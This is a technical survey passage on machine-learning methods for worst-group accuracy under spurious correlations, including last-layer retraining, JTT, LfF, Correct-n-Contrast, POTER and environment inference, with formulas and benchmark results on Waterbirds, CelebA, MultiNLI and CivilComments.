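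LaBonte and colleagues also varied the number of worst-group examples while holding the total constant. They started with about 92 CelebA photographs from each group and replaced blond men with blond women. WGA was 88.7% with all the blond men, 78.2% with 23 of them, and 61.1% with 2.5% of them, or about two photographs. ERM scored 44.1%. On CivilComments, cutting the worst group to 2.5% of its initial size lowered WGA by less than one point, so class balance accounts for nearly all of the gain there.

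Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from the same paper, tries to find minority examples without group labels. It compares the finished model $f$ with a copy $g$ saved early in training, and selects the $n$ held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most:

$$D = \arg\max_{|S| = n} \sum_{x \in S} \text{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,g(x)\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Only the $n$ selected examples need class labels, where $n$ is 20, 100 or 500. SELF then adjusts the existing last layer on these examples, with balanced classes, instead of fitting a new one. It still needs group labels on a validation set for tuning.

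A small calculation shows why disagreement should point to minority examples. Suppose both models score an example by $\alpha c + \beta s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ the spurious one, but one model puts $\delta$ less weight on $c$ and $\delta$ more on $s$. Their scores then differ by $\delta\,|s - c|$, which is zero for a majority example with $c = s = 1$ and $2\delta$ for a minority example with $c = 1$ and $s = -1$. LaBonte and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of examples whose features have equal magnitudes, assuming that the two models use the same features. The result holds whichever model relies more on the spurious feature. This matters for CivilComments, where WGA falls during training, so the early model's mistakes are a poor guide to the minority groups.

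SELF's selection rule contributes less than the headline results suggest. On CelebA, selecting examples by disagreement beat random selection by 3.7 points, but the random version varied by 6.4 points between runs. The set chosen by disagreement contained only about 2% blond men, compared with 1% in the held-out data. Random selection also beat retraining on the whole held-out set, so much of SELF's gain may come from adjusting the layer gently on a few examples. The evidence for disagreement is somewhat stronger on MultiNLI, where it beat random selection by 5.7 points.

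Finding more minority examples did not always help either. When SELF selected the examples with the highest loss, the worst group made up 51% of its CivilComments set, compared with 24% when it selected by disagreement, but WGA was 62.7% instead of 79.1%. After retraining, the model still misclassified more than 99% of the comments in the high-loss set. The frozen features apparently could not separate these comments, because they were unusually hard or mislabelled.

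### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps all the held-out examples and gives more weight to those that the ERM model predicts badly. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network by ERM on 80% of the training set and refit the last layer on the other 20%. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class of held-out example $i$, the example's weight is

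$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma \hat{p}_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j} \exp(-\gamma \hat{p}_j)}$$

The factor $\beta_y$ is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, so it corrects for unequal class sizes. The hyperparameter $\gamma$ sets how much more weight poorly predicted examples get. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the true class of one example and 0.95 to that of another example in the same class. With $\gamma = 4$, the first example gets $e^{4 \times 0.9} \approx 37$ times the weight of the second. With $\gamma = 0$, they get the same weight, and the method reduces to class-balanced retraining.

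AFR computes the weights once and then minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \phi) + \lambda \|\phi - \hat{\phi}\|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ is the new last layer and $\hat{\phi}$ the old one. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, so that it does not sacrifice the majority groups or overfit the few examples with large weights. Those can be very few. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land.

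AFR's weights came close to balancing the groups on Waterbirds, where each group had between 15% and 31% of the total weight at $\gamma = 4.4$. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, and every value of $\gamma$ from 0 to 30 beat ERM. AFR was behind DFR's published results by 2.5 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on MultiNLI, 1.4 on CivilComments and 6.3 on CelebA. It added 6% to ERM's training time on average, including the time to compute the embeddings, whereas Just Train Twice added 205%.

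AFR uses group labels only to tune $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the stopping point, so it needs very few. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly its full gain with five labelled validation examples. With the same five examples, DFR did worse than ERM because it had to fit the last layer to them. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR once more labels were available.

On CelebA, the weights cannot balance the groups. Blond men are the worst group, but the second-worst group is 14 times as large and receives most of the extra weight. At low $\gamma$, the blond men still counted for too little, and at $\gamma = 4$ accuracy fell on the other groups. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the best possible weights from the ERM model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Weighted retraining on the same data with true group labels reached a WGA of 86%, so the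 four-point gap comes from missing group information rather than a poor choice of formula.

### Why retraining works

A 2023 result from LaBonte and colleagues suggested that retraining the last layer might help even without better data. They split each training set at random, used 95% for class-balanced ERM and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, again with balanced classes. They used no group labels, even for tuning, and compared the retrained model with class-balanced ERM on all the data.

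| Benchmark | ERM on all training data | ERM on 95%, retraining on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 64.4% |

They called this a "free lunch" because both parts of the split have the same group imbalance and the procedure needs no extra data or labels. They did not determine the cause.

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. The majority group would mostly determine where that point lies, which could bias the last layer. Held-out embeddings would not collapse, so gradient descent could find the maximum-margin classifier on them, which in some settings has the best worst-group accuracy.

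To measure collapse, they compared the spread of embeddings within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between class means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring the value to zero. Storing the two matrices for ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace from random vectors, which took about 2 MiB. The value did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It was also similar on training and held-out data.

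There was also little evidence for the margin explanation. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had not converged to the maximum-margin solution, so reaching that solution can't explain its robustness. A group's smallest held-out margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments and around 0.5 on CelebA. The CelebA figure leaves room for some connection between margin and robustness.

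Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples across five values between 0.05 and 1, separately for ERM training and for retraining, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. They also trained the ERM baselines on the held-out data, so retraining had no advantage in sample size. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it did worse when the ratio was lower.

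They also found that the WGAs of the two methods rose and fell together. The correlation averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on CelebA it was only 0.35 for one of the five held-out ratios. Group balance is a convincing explanation because the ratios were controlled, though the correlation alone would not establish the cause.

Results on the unmodified benchmarks support the same conclusion. Without class balancing, retraining on data with the same group proportions as ERM's training data never clearly improved on ERM, and on MultiNLI plain ERM beat every version of retraining. With class balancing, retraining could make up for a poorly balanced first stage. On CelebA, for example, ERM with class weights did very badly, but retraining its last layer raised its WGA to that of the best class-balanced ERM model. Three combinations of balancing methods beat every ERM model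 by at least one standard deviation, but Hill and colleagues tried 16 combinations per dataset with three seeds each, so chance could produce a few such results.

LaBonte and colleagues' ERM baseline used balanced sampling, under which WGA collapses on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets where the split helped. The "free lunch" from retraining was therefore mostly a recovery of WGA that a bad choice of balancing had lost, and a better ERM baseline would have left less to gain. The 74.1% on CelebA equals what class subsampling alone achieved in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, although that paper used larger networks. On Waterbirds, the large gains came from retraining on the official validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set.

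Balance is only part of the explanation, though. When LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on the network's original training data, with the same class balancing, WGA changed by less than two points on every benchmark. Hill and colleagues always retrained on unseen data, so their experiments do not separate the effect of unseen data from that of balance. Together, the results suggest that retraining needs examples that are both unseen and better balanced. Versions that lack group labels will therefore probably not outperform DFR, which uses perfectly balanced groups.

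### Where retraining falls short

A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so retraining it is only a partial remedy when most of those features encode a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely less on texture by retraining its last layer on images with their textures replaced. When shape and texture conflicted, the original model classified by shape 21.4% of the time and the retrained one 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised this to 81.4%.

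Strong correlations cause a similar problem. In a five-class version of ColorMNIST where color matched the label in 99.5% of training images, DFR raised WGA from 0% to 80.4%, but ERM reached 94.5% when color and label were unrelated. The gap may come from poorer digit features or from remaining reliance on color. WGA cannot distinguish these causes, so a retrained model still needs a swap test.

Results on medical images have been much weaker than on birds and faces. Qiu and colleagues report results on a dataset of chest X-rays from two collections, where the task is to predict pneumonia and the spurious attribute is which collection the image came from. ERM had an average accuracy of 95.3% and a WGA of 4.4%. DFR raised WGA to 59.8% and AFR raised it to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell to 64.2% with DFR and 70.1% with AFR. Random guessing would score 50% on every group, so neither model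 is close to useful.

Errors in the group labels are another risk, and they affect the smallest group most. If 5% of the gender labels in CelebA's validation set are wrong, about 173 of the 182 blond men are still labelled as men, but so are about 144 of the 2,874 blond women. Only 55% of the 317 people labelled "blond men" are then men. After DFR balances the labelled groups, men make up about 27% of the blond examples and 50% of the non-blond examples, so being male is again evidence against blond hair. Even if only 1% of the labels are wrong, men make up 43% of the blond examples.

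Group weighting would produce the same proportions as subsampling on average. This fits the finding in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that the two methods have similar losses. Class-balanced retraining and AFR avoid the problem during training, but it can still affect AFR during tuning.

The official Waterbirds validation set would not show this effect, because its backgrounds are balanced within each class and random label errors don't change that balance. A test of DFR with noisy labels should therefore use a held-out set with unbalanced backgrounds. By the same arithmetic, nearly all the harmful errors in CelebA are in the smallest labelled group, so checking its 317 photographs by hand would remove most of the damage.

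## Using a first model's errors in place of group labels

Like AFR, several earlier methods rely on a first model's mistakes, but they use those mistakes to train a whole second network. They treat each mistake as a sign that the example belongs to a minority group, so this step needs no group labels.

### Why errors can mark the minority groups

These methods assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature. If so, a first model that is trained only briefly or deliberately weakened should get most majority examples right and most minority examples wrong.

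Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when this holds. They colored images of handwritten digits so that each of the ten digits had its own color in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognize the digits was 50.3% accurate on test images in which color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network whose training data had no such link. They then trained a network to recognize the colors instead, and its accuracy was 99.97%, almost the same as without the link.

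The correlation was equally strong in both experiments, but it did harm only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues call a correlation malignant if it does harm and benign if it doesn't. Under a malignant correlation, the loss on majority examples quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and fell later. Under a benign one, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

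*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to detect pneumonia learned quickly which source each X-ray came from, but a network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning the diagnosis.

### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side on the same batches. The first, $f_B$, is meant to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

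$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \text{GCE} = p^q\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{CE}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, and GCE approaches it as $q$ goes to zero. Nam and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7. An example with $p = 0.9$ then keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, but one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The network therefore learns little from examples that contradict the rule it has already learned.

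The second network, $f_D$, is the one that users keep. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight that measures its relative difficulty for the two networks:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

If $f_B$ gives the correct class of a minority example a probability of 0.05 and $f_D$ gives it 0.4, the example's weight is 0.77. For a majority example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04.

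Nam and colleagues smooth the losses with a moving average to keep training stable. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) argues that such stabilizing measures distort the weights, and proposes a different weighting that avoids them.

The deliberate bias in the first network was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained $f_B$ on the colored digits with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE, the second network's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ERM's. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy also learns part of the core task, so its losses separate the groups less clearly.

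On CelebA, LfF raised average accuracy over the two minority groups (here, blond men and non-blond women) from 52.5% to 81.2%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 83.4%. These figures are averages over the two groups, so WGA may be lower. On a five-class version of ColorMNIST with a 99.5% link between color and class, however, *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) reports a WGA of 0% for LfF, the same as for ERM.

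### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the paired training with two separate runs. Just Train Twice (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a first model $\hat{f}_{\text{id}}$ by ERM for only $T$ passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set, $E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat{f}_{\text{id}}(x_i) \ne y_i\}$.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
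4. Train the final model on this set by ERM.

The final model therefore minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if } \hat{f}_{\text{id}}(x_i) \ne y_i \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the first model misclassifies all 240 minority images in Waterbirds and 60 others, and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is 100.

| | Original training set | After repeating the errors |
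|---|---|---|
| Minority images | 240 | 24,000 |
| Majority images | 4,555 | 10,495 |
| Minority share | 5.0% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy of a background-only rule | 95.0% | 30.4% |

The original shortcut no longer helps, but the correlation has reversed, so a model could now gain by associating water with landbirds. With 25 repeats instead of 100, the minority share would be almost exactly half. The best value of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ therefore depends on how much of the error set comes from minority groups, which nobody can check without group labels. Liu and colleagues chose both $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and $T$ by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data.

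| Benchmark | $T$ | $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ | ERM, WGA | LfF, WGA | JTT, WGA | Group DRO, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 2 | 6 | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The first model for Waterbirds trained for sixty passes, but its training was still limited by very strong weight decay and a learning rate one hundredth of the ERM baseline's. On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, but its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points lower than ERM's. The ERM baselines in this comparison are well below those of Idrissi and colleagues, who found that JTT's average lead over ERM shrank to 0.6 points when both methods had the same search budget.

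### What JTT's error sets contain

Liu and colleagues afterwards checked the error sets against the training set's group labels. They measured recall, the share of the worst group that the error set contains, and precision, the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

| Benchmark | Worst group under ERM | Share of training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
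| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

These figures cover only one group per dataset, so low precision partly reflects errors from other groups that also need help. For Waterbirds, the published rates imply an error set of about 257 images, with 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. The error set therefore includes about half of the 240 minority images, but most of its images come from the majority groups.

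Repeating this error set 100 times raises the minority share to 39%, well short of the 70% in the illustration. It also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 64%, so JTT partly corrects for class imbalance. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, WGA fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead used the true group labels to repeat only minority images, WGA was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's.

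The class effect is even stronger on CelebA, where about 86% of the people in the error set are blond, and on CivilComments, where the error set contains nearly all the toxic comments and very few others. On CivilComments, JTT is therefore close to giving the toxic class six times its usual weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that class balancing alone matches group DRO's WGA on this dataset. Class-balanced sampling also beat JTT on average in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, and it needs only one training run.

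The group composition of the error set mattered more than the exact images in it. Replacing each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

JTT benefited from keeping its error set fixed for a long time. Liu and colleagues compared it with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a method that, at every step, selects the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss and minimizes their average loss. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in CVaR's selection varied between 1% and 10% during training, and WGA was 75.9%. JTT's WGA dropped to 77.1% when it updated its error set every 10 passes and to 72.1% when it did so every 20. Updating every 50 passes gave 88.6%, slightly better than never updating. Once the final model starts to classify minority examples correctly, frequent updates probably remove them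 from the set too soon.

### Correct-n-Contrast

Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), Zhang and colleagues' method, uses the first model's predictions to choose which examples the second model should learn similar representations for. The first model is a regularized ERM model, and CnC uses its prediction for each image as an estimate of the spurious attribute. For Waterbirds, a prediction of "waterbird" suggests a water background. These estimates matched the true attribute for 94.7% of images on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. Clustering the first model's embeddings worked better than using its predicted classes.

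Training then compares three kinds of example:

- An anchor, such as a waterbird that the first model called a waterbird.
- $M$ positives from the same class with a different prediction, such as waterbirds that the first model called landbirds, probably because of a land background.
- $N$ negatives from another class with the same prediction as the anchor, such as landbirds that the first model called waterbirds.

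If $z$, $z_m^+$ and $z_n^-$ are their embeddings, scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss for one anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z^\top z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(z^\top z_k^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(z^\top z_n^-/\tau)}$$

The loss falls as the anchor moves closer to the positives and away from the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply it distinguishes between degrees of similarity. Because the positives probably differ from the anchor in background and the negatives probably share it, the background is of no use for lowering this loss. The full objective adds ordinary classification:

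$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

So $\lambda$, $\tau$, $M$ and $N$ are hyperparameters, in addition to the first model's settings.

| Benchmark | JTT, WGA | CnC, WGA | CnC with true attribute labels, WGA | Group DRO, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, five classes | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 83.8% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
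| CelebA | 81.5% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 69.3% | 68.9% | Not tested | 69.8% |

On CelebA, CnC correctly classified about 13 more of the 180 blond men in the test set than JTT did. On CivilComments, CnC had no advantage in worst-group accuracy, and its average accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 91.1% for JTT.

The choice of pairs accounts for much of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, WGA on Waterbirds fell to 62.3%, about the same as their ERM baseline. With pairs chosen this way, a contrastive loss can still separate the classes by background.

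They also give a theoretical reason for bringing the groups of a class together. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ be the average distance between the embeddings of two groups in class $y$, taking the pair that is furthest apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{class average}} \le B C_1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + C_2 \max_g \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

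Here $B$ limits the size of the last layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change, $C_2$ is the highest possible loss and $|\mathcal{G}_y|$ is the number of groups in the class. Close embeddings therefore limit how far the worst group can fall behind, but the second term is large for small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with $\delta = 0.05$, that term is 73% of the highest possible loss. The bound supports the idea behind CnC but cannot explain its results on Waterbirds.

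### When the errors mark something else

If training of the first model stops too early, many of its errors have little to do with the shortcut, and if it stops too late, the model has memorized the minority examples and makes few errors. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 passes on Waterbirds and found that WGA was high between 40 and 60 but lower outside that range. The right range also depends on the learning rate and weight decay, so it does not carry over to other projects.

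Even a well-chosen stopping point does not help if the first model learns something other than the listed shortcut. This is harmless for the correlations Nam and colleagues call benign, because ERM does not rely on the attribute. It is harder to deal with when some groups do badly for several reasons, as in MultiNLI. There, JTT's precision and recall imply that the first model misclassified roughly 30% of the training pairs. Entailments with a negation word, which contradict the shortcut, were only 1.14 times as common in the error set as in the training data. JTT therefore mostly repeated pairs that were difficult for other reasons. Its WGA was 4.7 points above ERM's in Liu and colleagues' test, but Idrissi and colleagues found no gain.

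LfF had a similar problem on CivilComments, where deliberately biasing the first network evidently did not help. When Liu and colleagues tuned $q$, the best value was 0.00001, which makes GCE practically the same as ordinary cross-entropy. When a dataset contains two shortcuts, the first network's errors may reveal only the one it learns first.

Errors in the guessed attribute hurt both JTT and CnC, but they hurt CnC less. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the true colors of ColorMNIST as first-stage predictions, then replaced a share of them at random. With 25% replaced, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.4% to 43.6% for JTT and from 80.6% to 53.2% for CnC.

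### Mislabelled examples in the error set

Images with wrong class labels can also end up in the first model's error set. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the Waterbirds labels are wrong and the first model predicts from the background alone. Its error set contains the $4{,}555\eta$ majority images with wrong labels and the $240(1-\eta)$ minority images with correct ones. These are equal in number when $\eta$ is 5.0%, the minority share of the training set. At 10%, about 68% of the error set is mislabelled. Repeating the error set 100 times would leave wrong labels on 64% of the new training set, which could teach the final model to systematically confuse the two kinds of bird.

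*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from October 2026, compares several methods on Waterbirds after flipping training labels at random. The paper's own method is POTER. Its JTT figures come from a 2022 paper by Oh and colleagues.

| Labels flipped | JTT, WGA | AFR, WGA | Group DRO, WGA | POTER, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
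| 10% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 72.9% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 85.3% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy at 20% and 30% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which is consistent with the arithmetic. JTT reduces to ERM when $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, so retuning on clean validation data might have prevented some of the collapse.

POTER avoids using errors altogether. It compares the training data with a small reference set of validation examples that have group labels:

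1. Choose the reference examples. For the original Waterbirds, these are the 599 validation images from the two minority groups.
2. Compute an embedding $\phi(x)$ of every image with a network pretrained on ImageNet.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution, where moving an example costs the squared distance between embeddings. This is an optimal transport problem.
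4. Read off each training example's dual potential $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight.
5. Give the example a weight proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are.
6. Rescale the weights so that every class has the same total, cap the largest ones, and train one network by sampling with these weights.

If a landbird on land is wrongly labeled "waterbird", JTT would probably put it in the error set. POTER compares it with real waterbirds on land and gives it a low weight because it looks different from them. Training examples also share a limited amount of reference weight, so a large cluster of similar images cannot all get high weights. When a simpler version used only the distance to the nearest reference images, WGA on the original Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

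POTER also performed well when the wrong labels were concentrated in the minority groups. With 60% of those groups' labels flipped, its WGA was 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. Its advantage was smaller in other tests. On CelebA with 30% random noise, it scored 78.2%, compared with 77.8% for Oh and colleagues' method for noisy labels. On CivilComments at the same noise level, AFR matched its score.

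The method needs few reference examples, and some of their class labels can be wrong. About 60 reference images were enough for a WGA of 89.8% on the original Waterbirds. With the full reference set and 30% of its class labels flipped, WGA was still 82.5%, even though the flips meant that most reference images labelled as waterbirds were landbirds. It is less clear which examples the reference set should contain. For random label noise, the paper uses equal numbers of majority and minority examples in each class instead of minority examples alone, and practitioners may not know which kind of noise their data has.

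### Flagging examples after convergence

In August 2026, Kumar proposed a way to avoid choosing a stopping point. A fully trained ERM model makes almost no training errors, but if it has memorized the minority examples one by one, a small change to one of those images may change its prediction. Its predictions on majority examples should be more stable because those examples follow a shared rule.

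Kumar blurs every training image with a fixed filter about a tenth of the image's width and flags those whose predicted class changes. This takes two predictions per image and no group labels. On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Its recall over both minority groups was 70.4% and its precision was 36.6%. JTT's error set has a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46%, calculated from the counts above.

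Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains from the original pretrained network, sampling the four resulting sets equally often. WGA rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used true group labels. Kumar argues that false alarms do little harm, because they only give some majority images extra weight. But they do dilute the correction. Minority images make up about 22% of the sampled images, up from 5% originally, whereas true group labels would bring them to 50%.

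The evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed, with no direct comparison with JTT or similar methods. The ERM baseline is also well below Idrissi and colleagues' tuned one. Blurring may work on Waterbirds for a different reason. It removes fine detail from the bird but leaves the background's color and layout, so it could simply reveal which predictions depend on the bird. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as the metal token on a chest X-ray, blurring might flag the majority examples instead.

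## Inferring hidden groups and environments

Kumar's flags and JTT's error sets both split the training data into examples that follow the shortcut and examples that seem to contradict it. Other methods put more effort into this split and then leave the training to an existing method. They work in two steps:

1. Infer a partition of the training data without using group labels.
2. Run a method that needs groups, such as group DRO or subsampling, on the inferred groups.

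Researchers call the inferred group labels pseudo-labels. Some methods infer groups directly. Others infer two environments, subsets of the data in which the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label differs in strength, and then combine them with the class labels to form groups. In Waterbirds, the ideal split has one environment with all the birds shown on their usual background and another with the rest. Combining these two environments with the two classes gives the four true groups.

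### Clustering within each class

GEORGE (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) assumes that the groups within a class form separate clusters in the embeddings of an ERM model. It trains that model, clusters the embeddings within each class, and uses the clusters as the groups for group DRO. It needs no group labels, even for validation.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for GEORGE. On the five-class ColorMNIST, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 76.4%, close to the 78.5% that group DRO reached with true group labels, while ERM scored 0%. On Waterbirds it reached 76.2%, compared with 90.7% for group DRO, and on CelebA only 53.7%, compared with 89.3%. Group DRO also used group labels for tuning, which may explain part of the gap. But the clusters probably match gender in CelebA much less well than they match color in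 ColorMNIST, because faces also differ in pose and lighting, and clusters can form around any of these differences.

The clustering method in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) assumes that the spurious feature is so strong that it pulls minority examples towards the wrong class. The method computes the mean embedding of each class and finds the mean closest to each example. If that mean belongs to another class, the method assigns the example to the minority part of its own class.

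Their theory uses two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a spurious attribute $a = \pm 1$ that equals $y$ with probability $\rho$. The core feature has the value $y$ and the spurious feature the value $Ba$, so the class means lie at $\pm\left((2\rho-1)B,\, 1\right)$. Comparing the squared distances to the two means shows that an example is closer to the wrong one exactly when

$$1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2\, a y < 0$$

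This never happens to a majority example, for which $ay = 1$, but it happens to every minority example if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. The spurious feature has to be only about 5% larger than the core feature when $\rho = 0.95$, but 2.2 times as large when $\rho = 0.6$.

Li and colleagues then average the means of the two parts of each class to estimate what the class mean would be if the parts were equally large. They learn to scale and shift each embedding channel to move examples towards this point, and they fit a new last layer on examples sampled equally from both parts. These steps take seconds once the embeddings are available. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments.

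The Waterbirds result provides little evidence about the inferred groups. Li and colleagues fit their transformation on the balanced validation data, where $\rho$ is 0.5, so the condition cannot hold for any $B$ if the class means come from the same data. LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining did slightly better on Waterbirds without inferring any groups. It did much worse on CelebA, so Li and colleagues' CelebA result is better evidence for their method. Their CivilComments score is well above DFR's published result, but a different definition of the groups may explain some of the difference.

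### Searching for the split that most violates invariance

A core feature should mean the same thing everywhere. If $\Phi(x)$ is a model's output for input $x$, a given output $h$ should go with the same average label in both environments:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h,\, e_2]$$

A model that uses only the background violates this condition if waterbirds are common on water in one environment and rare on water in the other. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which keeps a reference model fixed, usually one trained by ERM, and searches for the two environments in which that model violates the condition most.

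To measure the violation, EIIL borrows a penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that trains one classifier to be optimal in several known environments at once. The penalty multiplies the model's scores by a number $w$ and asks how fast an environment's loss changes at $w = 1$. If rescaling the scores would lower the loss, the model is not optimal there. EIIL gives each of the $N$ training examples a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and maximizes the penalty over these probabilities:

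$$q^* = \arg\max_{q} \sum_{e} \left\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\left(w\,\Phi(x_i), y_i\right) \right\|_{w=1}$$

This objective rewards putting the model's correct predictions in one environment and its mistakes in the other. With the logistic loss, an example that the model gets right by a margin of 2 contributes −0.24 to the gradient, and an example that it gets wrong by the same margin contributes +1.76. These terms cancel over the whole training set if the scale of the scores is already optimal, but they don't cancel within environments split this way. EIIL's split can therefore resemble JTT's error set. On CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation, the two environments were exactly the correctly classified and the misclassified comments.

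Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the spurious attribute, the strongest violation comes from separating the examples in which attribute and label agree from those in which they disagree, which is the ideal split for Waterbirds. Their reference model for Waterbirds did not rely only on the spurious attribute, but most of the minority images still ended up in the same environment. The reference model worked better when they stopped its training early.

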